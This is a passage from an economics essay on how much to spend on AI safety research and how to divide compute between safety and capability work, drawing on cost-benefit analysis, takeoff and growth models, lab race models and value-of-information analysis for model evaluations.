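| Jones's baseline curve | 0.0012 | $41 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.014 | $470 billion |
| Jones's elasticity of 0.01, starting from $10 billion | 0.024 | $810 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.069 | $2,360 billion |

The highest guess is nearly 60 times the lowest, and the money would be wasted only at the lowest. Jones's own two guesses differ by a factor of 20. The elasticity was meant as a cautious minimum, but for a budget this small it gives a much more optimistic estimate than the curve does.

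Measuring the elasticity would help, but a measurement at today's budget might not apply to a much larger one. Under Jones's curve, the elasticity is nearly zero when spending is tiny and rises as spending grows. In the cases Jones reports, it lies between 0.06 and 0.7 at the recommended budgets. A funder who found that a 10 percent increase in safety spending had little effect couldn't conclude that a hundredfold increase would also have little effect.

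Shulman and Thornley defend their guess by imagining a very large number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claiming that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. People have no practice in telling one in a thousand from one in fifty thousand, so either could sound like a low bar, but here the difference decides whether the money is well spent. Their guess also doesn't isolate the effect of AI spending, because at most $10 billion of the total is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics.

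### From a total to a share

Jones's model gives a total for safety, so calculating safety's share also requires a figure for capability research. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending. If that held for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which together spend about $90 billion a year on compute, about $66 billion would be left for all research. At the starting split, $4 billion of that would be for safety research and $62 billion for other research.

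| Safety spending a year | Where the figure comes from | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Starting split | 6% |
| $34 billion | Jones's rough case, spread over ten years | 35% |
| $100 billion | A third of 1% of US GDP | 62% |
| $310 billion | 1% of US GDP | 83% |

The third figure comes from August 2025 slides in which Jones calls it "straightforward to justify". Spending at that level would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

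The last three totals are far above what anyone spends now. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. One percent of US GDP is about 3,000 times that. The comparison is out of date, but 1 percent of GDP is still nearly 80 times the $4 billion a year estimated above for Anthropic and OpenAI.

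In Jones's model, the money for safety comes out of consumption rather than capability research, so the shares in the table don't show how to divide a research budget. The model also takes AI development as given. If labs doubled their capability research and the risk stayed the same, the recommended safety spending wouldn't change, and safety's share of research would fall. A lab manager with a fixed stock of chips faces a different choice, because moving chips to safety slows capability research.

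The money is not all for research, either. Jones counts anything that lowers the risk, and the slides mention slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medicine. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that spending on safety can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI is built. If a government delayed a powerful model by a year, the lost income would count toward the 1 percent, but safety researchers might receive nothing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also find that very large safety spending is worthwhile, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop such AI at all.

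Shulman and Thornley's much smaller figure, $10 billion over ten years, is easier to act on. At $1 billion a year, it is within the range of Anthropic's present spending on safety compute. On their most cautious assumptions, including a life valued at $7 million and a discount rate of 7 percent, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

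### If the risk is low

Many forecasters think the risk is well below 1 percent over ten years. The median superforecaster's estimate comes to about 0.05 percent, and at that level the optimal spending under Jones's formula is zero. The model therefore doesn't justify large spending against every risk above zero, although Gilson quotes Jones as saying, "Even if the probability is 1%, we're willing to take actions."

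Even a low risk could justify spending much more than now. A 0.05 percent chance that every American dies is an expected loss of $1.7 trillion. Under Gordon and Loeb's limit, spending could then reach $63 billion a year for ten years, if there were measures good enough to justify it. Lashkari adds that people who don't trust any estimate of the odds may prefer to plan for the worst plausible one, which would raise the budget.

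*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives another reason to think the risk is low. It objects that Jones and others assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, when it might have reasons to help them. This affects only funders whose estimate left out that possibility, because Jones's formula uses the probability of extinction itself. Anyone who thinks a badly aligned AI would probably leave people alone can enter a lower number.

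### Covid and asteroids

Jones supports the large totals by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people, so it might reasonably spend as much against a larger risk from AI. Jones admits that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount. The pandemic was also visibly killing people while the country was paying to stop it. The economist Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects every country, including those that paid nothing.

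Chevalier thinks asteroids are a better comparison. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024. Chevalier generously counts $3 billion, and guesses that the work lowered the chance of an asteroid killing the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million. If a government valued lives at $750,000 when spending on AI, spending 1 percent of GDP a year would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points.

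The small budget for asteroid defence is good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends, but weaker evidence that spending that much would be a mistake. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all, so the small budget doesn't seem to reflect public indifference. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. The asteroid figure is also uncertain, because the chance of deflecting a dangerous asteroid is a guess.

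### Cheaper ways to save lives

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the value Jones uses. A government that counts only its own citizens can mostly ignore this objection, since it isn't choosing between AI safety and malaria nets in Africa. A foundation can't ignore it, but it can count everyone a catastrophe would kill, in any country. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 820,000 expected lives worldwide, which is worth up to $4.1 billion at $5,000 a life. A US government that counted only Americans, at $10 million each, could pay up to $340 billion for the same reduction. AI safety therefore has to be about 80 times as cost-effective to justify funding from the foundation as from the government.

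Either funder might also find that the field can't use so much money quickly. Jones's curve depends only on the total spent, so it doesn't account for the waste from growing a research field to many times its size in a year.

### Future generations

In one variation on the baseline, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. This triples what is at stake and raises the recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With the units corrected, the recommended spending rises from zero to about 2.7 percent. So under Jones's baseline assumptions about risk and effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the future generation is counted, contrary to the claim that a purely selfish calculation is enough to justify it.

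Shulman and Thornley can leave future generations out of their analysis because they expect a larger benefit from each dollar spent. They value a fall of 0.1 percentage points in catastrophic risk at $646 billion, using the lowest government figure for the value of a life and the highest discount rate. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Counting only those years still gives a benefit of $517 billion, more than the $400 billion cost.

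They also think governments should avoid arguments based on future generations. If the loss of all future people outweighs nearly everything else, a government should make enormous sacrifices now to reduce the risk by a tiny amount. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would reject this. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for major regulations, people pay roughly what they would choose to pay for their own safety.

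In their view, governments would lose little safety by funding only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because these include the best ones and the rest add less and less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape leads to extinction, so the risk of extinction is 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point. Halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. This reasoning is less convincing for AI. If the problem of controlling very capable systems has one difficult solution, the first $100 billion might achieve little and the next $100 billion a great deal.

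A cost-benefit analysis can still count people's concern for the future by including what they would pay to act on it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each to protect later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for anyone now alive, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild. The amount could grow with public attention. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

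How much weight future people deserve also depends on the risks that come after this one. If humanity is likely to face an equally large risk every decade, surviving this one adds fewer future generations than it would if the danger soon passed. A funder who is very pessimistic about later risks therefore has less reason to pay to reduce this one for the sake of people not yet born.

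## Models that calculate the best split

Cost-benefit analysis gives a total for safety, but someone must still decide what to compare it with. A more direct approach is to describe how safety research and other AI research affect the outcome, then calculate the split that gives the best result. Agricultural economists developed a general method for this, and since 2016 other economists have built models of growth, danger and competition that apply to AI.

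### Mathematical programming in agriculture

A mathematical programme has an objective to maximise, quantities the funder can choose, and limits on those choices. In agricultural research, the objective is usually the total economic gain, the funder chooses how much to spend on each research programme, and the main limit is the budget. The funder also needs a research production function for each research programme, which shows how much another dollar adds at each level of spending.

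If each programme's benefit per dollar stayed the same however much it received, the calculation would give the whole budget to the best one. Economists therefore have to include diminishing returns, or several limits at once, to get a mixed budget. They usually approximate diminishing returns by dividing each programme's budget into bands. Scientists estimate the programme's gains at, say, 75, 100 and 125 percent of its present budget, and each band yields less per dollar than the one before.

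The table shows invented bands for a lab with 100 units of research compute.

| Use of compute | Units in the band | Value of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, first band | 5 | 8 |
| Capability, first band | 70 | 5 |
| Safety, second band | 10 | 4 |
| Capability, second band | 20 | 3 |
| Capability, third band | 20 | 2 |
| Safety, third band | 15 | 1.5 |

The lab allocates compute to the most valuable bands first and runs out three-quarters of the way through capability's second band, so safety gets 15 units and capability gets 85.

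Now suppose the lab has only 130 researchers, and each unit of compute needs four researchers if it goes to safety but one if it goes to capability. The first plan would need 145 researchers. The best feasible plan gives safety 10 units and capability 90, so the shortage of people cuts the safety share by a third even though safety research is as valuable as before. Economists run the calculation with the present staff to find short-run priorities, then relax that limit to see what the funder should train people for.

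Funders have rarely used the method for strategic decisions. It needs estimates of economic surplus for every programme at three or more levels of funding, and most research systems struggle to produce them. Extra objectives also multiply the work. With four objectives and six settings for the weights, the analyst may have to show the funder 216 possible budgets.

In 1992, the economists Scobie and Jacobsen calculated the best split of wool research funding for the Australian Wool Corporation. They divided the research into five stages of production and manufacturing, and their model included a penalty for moving away from the current budget. The study compared parts of one industry, all of which had a market for their output. A funder dividing AI research has to assume a value for any output that has no market.

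### A small model of the split

A model with only three numbers is enough to show which assumptions matter. Let $s$ be safety's share of research compute. The funder chooses $s$ to maximise

$$\left(L + \sqrt{1-s}\right)\left(1 - d\,e^{-10s}\right)$$

The first bracket is the value of the world if there is no catastrophe. On this scale, 1 is AI's full benefit when all research compute goes to capability, and $L$ is the value of everything that exists now. The second bracket is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys both AI's benefit and what already exists. The risk is $d$ without safety research, and it halves with every 7 percentage points added to safety's share.

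| Value of what exists now ($L$) | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 29% | 39% |

The best safety share in the top left corner is zero because only AI's benefits are at stake there. Moving the first percentage point of compute to safety reduces those benefits by half a percent and lowers the risk only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. If the present world is also at stake and is worth ten times as much as AI's full benefit, the same move gives up less than 0.05 percent of the total value, so the reduction in risk is clearly worthwhile.

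If $L$ is 0, safety research is worth funding only if the risk is above 4.8 percent. If $L$ is 10, the threshold is 0.45 percent. The starting split of 6 percent is right for a risk of 9.2 percent when $L$ is 0 and 0.85 percent when $L$ is 10. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree widely about the split if they have different views on how much AI will add to what we already have.

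The 10 in the exponent is a guess at how well safety research works. With $L$ at 0 and a risk of 10 percent, the best share is 2 percent if this number is 5, 7 percent if it is 10 or 20, and 5 percent if it is 40. The share is small when safety research hardly works because the research isn't worth much money, and it falls again once the research works so well that a little funding is enough.

The formula also assumes that enough safety research could remove nearly all the risk. If it could remove at most half, as in Jones's baseline for total safety spending, the best share at a 10 percent risk would fall from 7 to 1 percent with $L$ at 0, and from 29 to 23 percent with $L$ at 10.

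The square root determines how much benefit is lost when compute is taken from capability research, and it probably overstates that loss. In the formula, halving capability research permanently destroys 29 percent of AI's benefits, but in reality most of that 29 percent might only arrive later. The formula doesn't include time, so it can't be used to distinguish a delay from a loss, or to decide whether safety research should come early or late.

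*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build very capable AI. It proposes a similar exponential curve, but one that includes time. The chance that a system is safe is $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is how long developers wait and $\lambda$ is how fast they learn. More safety spending raises $\lambda$, with diminishing returns. A developer can make up for a small safety budget by waiting longer.

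### A takeoff period month by month

Gan's model tracks capability, danger and safety knowledge over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts. The period lasts 18 months if 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so cutting capability research causes less delay than in the small model. Halving it postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

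The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of this in any month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

$$\left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

- $F$ is capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising.
- $h(F)$ is the danger from having models of that capability in use for a month.
- $k(F)$ is the danger from each further gain in capability, however long it takes.
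- $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge.

Slower progress keeps the lab at each level of capability for longer, which increases the first kind of danger. But it also gives researchers more time to build up safety knowledge before the most dangerous models arrive. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is.

When safety gets 5 percent of compute, the knowledge gained each month lowers all later danger by about 8 percent. Half of this learning would continue without any dedicated compute, for example through what the lab learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so nearly tripling the share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only 36 percent. But the gain accumulates. By month 18, the danger at a given capability and pace is 12 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge, compared with 21 percent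 if the share had stayed at 5 percent.

A regulator looks for the safest division of compute that keeps customers' losses within a limit. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The table shows the results when all the extra safety compute comes out of customers' share, so that capability research keeps its 50 percent.

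| Policy | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 23% | 58% |
| Two stages, with a switch at $F = 0.3$ | 25.8%, then 5% | 34%, then 9% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, 5% from $F = 0.5$ | Over 40% at first, then 9% | 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the policy removes about half of the danger that builds up over the period.

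These results describe a scenario whose 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the project judges that a much more cautious regime would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage policy would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, full speed would carry a 98 percent risk, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 97 percent.

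The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help control its successors. If the danger from AI systems in use instead continued from its rate at the end of takeoff, falling only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be above 99 percent with or without the extra safety compute. Anyone who expects a long period of danger therefore can't use the fall from 75 to 51 percent as a forecast of what safety spending would achieve.

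### Customers or capability research

The regulator can take the extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. If it takes compute from customers, they get less service immediately, but better models arrive on time. If it takes compute from capability research, customers keep theirs but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the period ends. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days.

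At the constant share of 14.8 percent, moving another percentage point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than moving it from customers, because safety researchers gain time as well as compute. Which source is better overall also depends on how many of the lab's chips customers can use after the takeoff period. In Gan's main case, capability research should give up the compute if customers will then be able to use less than 63.5 percent of the chips. If they will be able to use more, finishing on time is valuable enough to customers that they should give up compute now.

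Several changes to the assumptions would reverse this answer. For example, if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, each percentage point matters less to its pace, and the extra safety compute should come from capability research regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability work. However, the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

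The way the model values customer services is even less certain. It assumes that value rises with the square root of the compute customers get. If the value of extra service diminishes much faster than that, as short-run estimates of demand for language models suggest, the compute for safety should come from capability research in almost every case. If the value hardly diminishes, the compute should come from customer services instead.

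When the budget is small, where the compute comes from has little effect on safety. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.9 percentage points under the best twelve-stage policies. With a budget six times as large, it lowers the chance by 9 to 16 points, because customers have little compute left to give and losing each further unit harms them more. A funder planning a modest increase can therefore spend less time deciding where the compute comes from and more deciding when to use it.

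### Early or late

Customers lose the same amount of value under the constant and twelve-stage policies, but the twelve-stage policy leaves a risk nearly 7 points lower because it devotes more compute to safety early. Knowledge reduces danger from the month it is gained onward, so earlier knowledge protects more months. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models, and a given share of its compute provides less valuable service.

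The case for doing safety research early is weaker if the research becomes much more productive as models improve. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period for safety's compute to rise relative to customers' compute, and even that might not be enough. Dario Amodei argues that researchers can learn far more from current models than from those of a few years ago, which makes such growth plausible but doesn't show how fast it would be. Early results may also stop working on later models. If half the protection from early knowledge disappears by the end of the period, there is less reason to do so much of the research at the start.

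The early start also depends on a lab being able to use the extra compute immediately. In the model, a lab raises safety's share of its compute from 5 percent to more than a third overnight and loses nothing. A real lab would lose some of the first months to finding researchers and planning experiments. If the model penalised sudden changes, as Scobie and Jacobsen did for wool, it would favour a more gradual increase that started before the takeoff period.

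### Safety spending as societies grow richer

Growth models cover decades, and they lead to the opposite conclusion about timing. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) models how to divide research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, another holiday or a larger house adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have is worth more. Under common assumptions about preferences, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so safety should take a growing share of research. In some cases, the best growth rate for consumption falls to zero.

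Rising spending on health is the main evidence for this pattern. Jones finds that a growing share of research money in the US and other rich countries goes to health, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy could be another shift towards safety. But ageing populations and health insurance would also raise health spending. People can also see the benefits of a cancer drug in their own lives, so their willingness to pay for one is weak evidence about spending to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

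Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to human extinction. Technology $A$ sets the most that society could consume, and society actually consumes a fraction $x$ of it. The yearly danger is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of danger. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer. That sacrifice includes the cost of banning risky products as well as spending on protection.

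At first, a society that makes the best choices gives up no consumption for safety, because it is poor and values extra consumption highly. The danger rises as technology advances. Eventually the society is rich enough to start sacrificing consumption for safety, and the danger falls. Whether it falls fast enough for long-run survival depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar by about two-thirds. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if $\gamma$ is above 1. At 1 or below, people always value extra consumption enough to keep accepting too much danger.

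An example with $\gamma$ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year starts in 1949, when nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. In this example, the danger is about 0.1 percent a year now and begins to fall around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. In the long run consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year, but the fraction of potential consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years, because safety and precaution eventually take nearly all of it.

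A fixed percentage is hard to defend over long periods. In an earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner shows that spending a constant share of output on safety keeps the danger constant only in the special case where a larger economy is neither more nor less dangerous at that share.

The disagreement about timing comes mostly from different assumptions. The regulator in Gan's model gives customer services the same weight at every date, so they don't become less important as wealth grows, and the danger ends after a year or two. In the growth models, the danger never quite ends, and extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. A lab planning for a short takeoff should therefore give more weight to the case for spending early, while a government setting research policy for the next half-century has more reason to let safety's share rise with income.

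Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster technological progress usually improves the chance of survival, because it shortens the dangerous period and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. The 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. This argument is about speeding up all technology together, so it does not necessarily favour capability research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that encouraging vaccines while discouraging methods of engineering germs may reduce risk more than speeding up both. If each new technology carries its own risk when someone first develops it, developing it sooner may not reduce the risk at all.

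Growth models can also be too optimistic about how societies choose. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the research, Carl Shulman objects that the models treat the world's policy on existential risk as one collective decision that weighs danger against consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that AI could depart from the usual pattern if developers fix its values before people recognise the danger, because the later willingness to pay for safety would come too late.

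### When labs race

Competing labs don't make a collective decision. A lab that moves compute to safety bears the whole cost of slowing down, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk. Changing the small model slightly shows the effect. Suppose several identical labs compete for one prize, and each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its pace of progress. Lab $i$ chooses its safety share $s_i$ to maximise

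$$\frac{\sqrt{1-s_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{1-s_j}}\left(1 - 0.1\,e^{-10s_i}\right)$$

so it wants to win and then avoid a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance if the winner does no safety research. Each lab's best share is 13 percent if there are two labs, 9 percent if there are five and 7 percent if there are twenty. If all of them raised their shares together, none would lose any of its chance of winning, but a lab that did so alone would.

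*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. When the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

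The number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AI safer. Giving each firm more compute can lower the risk when few firms are racing, because they spend part of it on safety, but raises the risk when many are. A credible promise by one firm to invest more in safety should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project could have the same effect.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidising the most careful lab can increase risk. In their model, labs buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Subsidising a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals typically makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes it more dangerous. A large enough subsidy to a single lab could make the risk as low as the funder liked. They also find that more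 expensive compute improves safety in a race between similar labs only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does.

Other models are about when rivals would slow down voluntarily. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed while safety improves at a steady rate that they can't change. In one pattern of behaviour, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. This matters for policy because an agreement among labs could remove the contest without making any of them more patient.

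Some experimental evidence supports the idea that losing ground makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game leaves out boards, regulators and reputations, so it can't show how large the effect is in companies.

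Even without a race, a lab may spend too little on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The provider may underinvest because its customers keep part of the benefit of a safer model. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A lab's current split is therefore poor evidence of what would be best for society, even if the lab chose it carefully.

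### Research that serves both aims

The models so far mostly treat the two kinds of research as separate, but each can help the other. The next table shows the small model with these spillovers added, assuming a 10 percent risk and a single funder.

| Spillover | Best safety share if $L$ = 0 | Best safety share if $L$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 29% |
| Safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as capability compute does | 9% | 32% |
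| Safety compute advances capability half as much | 13% | 37% |
| Capability compute improves safety a twentieth as much as safety compute does | 2% | 25% |
| Capability compute improves safety a tenth as much | 0% | 21% |

Safety research deserves a larger share if it also advances capability, because funding it then slows progress less. If capability research also advances safety, safety's best share falls. Even a small spillover matters because there is so much capability research. At the starting split of 94 units of capability research to 6 of safety research, a spillover of one twentieth does as much for safety as 4.7 more units of safety research.

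The best-known example of spillover from safety to capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models less harmful and much more useful. It shows that the effect can be large, but it probably isn't typical, because labs adopted the technique partly for its usefulness. Much other safety work, such as testing whether a model would help to make a weapon, has no obvious way to make models more capable. The figure of a fifth in the table is Gan's assumption for cases with spillover, not a measurement.

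Evidence for the opposite spillover, from capability research to safety research, is also indirect. Safety researchers need capable models to study the problems they cause, and can use those models to speed up their own work. Both points support Amodei's argument about current models. They show that some capability progress has helped safety research, but not that another unit of capability compute would still help, now that safety researchers have powerful models to study.

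The best split also depends on whether safety researchers learn from capability progress or simply from having time. In Gan's model, half of safety learning requires time but no dedicated compute, so slowing capability research gives the lab more time to learn. If that fraction were nine-tenths, extra safety compute would achieve little, and the regulator should take any it wanted from capability research, regardless of how much compute customers could use later. But if this learning came from capability research, slowing that research would also slow the learning, which would weaken the case for taking compute from capability research.

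Faster capability progress also makes danger arrive sooner, which the small model leaves out. In Gan's model, if the regulator keeps a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, spillover raises the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But spillover also brings better models sooner, so customers lose less when compute goes to safety research. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore allocate more compute to safety and lower the chance of catastrophe to 53.2 percent.

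Spillover also explains why a constant split chosen before anyone knows how safety research works can fall well short of the best one. Across the ten possibilities without spillover that Gan tests, with the same limit on lost services, the chosen split is within 0.15 percentage points of the best one available. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points. If customers can use all the freed chips after the takeoff period, finding out in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate that gap, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

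## The value of research as information for a later decision

Some research is worth paying for because it improves a later decision, even if it has no other benefit. Health economists use value-of-information analysis to judge clinical trials by whether the result would change a treatment decision and how much patients would gain if it did. The method suits safety research that measures danger, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), because a company can use the results to decide whether to release a system.

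### How health economists value a trial

Suppose a health service has to choose between an old treatment and a new one. The new one looks better on present evidence but might be worse. If the service has to decide today, it should adopt the new treatment and accept the risk of being wrong. A trial is valuable if it might reveal the mistake in time to change the decision.

The expected value of perfect information is how much better the choice would turn out, on average, if the service knew the truth before choosing. Let $U(d,\theta)$ be the benefit of option $d$ when the truth is $\theta$, and let $E_\theta$ be the average over everything that might be true. Then

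$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_d U(d,\theta)\right] - \max_d E_\theta\left[U(d,\theta)\right]$$

The expected value of perfect information is how much better a decision-maker would do, on average, by learning the truth before choosing than by picking the option that is best on average. No real trial reveals the whole truth, so this is the most that any research on the question could be worth. The expected value of sample information is the same kind of gain for one particular study with imperfect results. A funder should enlarge a study until another participant would cost more than their data would be worth, and shouldn't start it if its value wouldn't cover its cost at any size.

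*The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a further trial at different sizes. The researchers' original statistical target was another 1,267 participants, which would cost £2.37 million. A trial with 840 would cost £1.85 million and have a slightly higher value after costs, £241.7 million against £241.5 million, because the last 427 participants would cost £520,000 and add information worth only about £320,000. The choice of outcomes to measure matters much more than the number of participants. If the researchers recorded only clinical outcomes, and not costs or quality of life, the larger trial would be worth £17.2 million.

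Analysts can also find out which uncertainties are worth reducing. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* compares tests for kidney injury and estimates that perfect information would be worth £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million over ten years. Better estimates of the costs would be worth about £9 million, but better estimates of patients' quality of life would be worth nothing, because they wouldn't change the choice of test.

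Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tried the method in a programme that commissions research for Britain's National Health Service. They analysed four topics, including eye screening and low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. For each, they built a model of the treatment decision, estimated how uncertain it was, and calculated what more research would be worth. Each topic took about six weeks of full-time work, and the results were ready in time for the programme's expert panels to use. Their summary reports no change in what the programme funded.

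Value-of-information analysis is still unusual. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies published between 2000 and 2020, and only six used value of information or another purely quantitative approach. Most relied on surveys or consensus meetings. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, object that such procedures lack transparency and may give interest groups too much influence. Consensus also seldom leads researchers to stop studying a question. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026), which advises researchers on when to keep testing ways of running trials, added a value-of-information criterion because its other five criteria were unlikely ever to rule out another study.

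### Deploying or delaying

Suppose an AI lab has to decide whether to deploy a new system. Deployment is worth 1 if the system is safe and −5 if it is dangerous, and delay is worth 0.2 either way. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4 on average, so the lab should deploy. If the lab could first find out for certain whether the system was safe, it would deploy a safe system and delay a dangerous one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.52.

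Real evaluations misclassify some systems, so the last column of the table gives the value of an evaluation that flags 80 percent of dangerous systems but also 10 percent of safe ones.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without research | Value of that choice | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5% | Deploy | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
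| 10% | Deploy | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 13% | Either | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 30% | Delay | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 50% | Delay | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | Delay | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the chance of danger is about 13 percent, because deploying and delaying are then equally good. If the chance is 90 percent, the lab should delay anyway, and research would only occasionally show that it could deploy instead. So a higher risk doesn't always make this kind of research more valuable, whereas under burden matching safety's share always rises with the risk.

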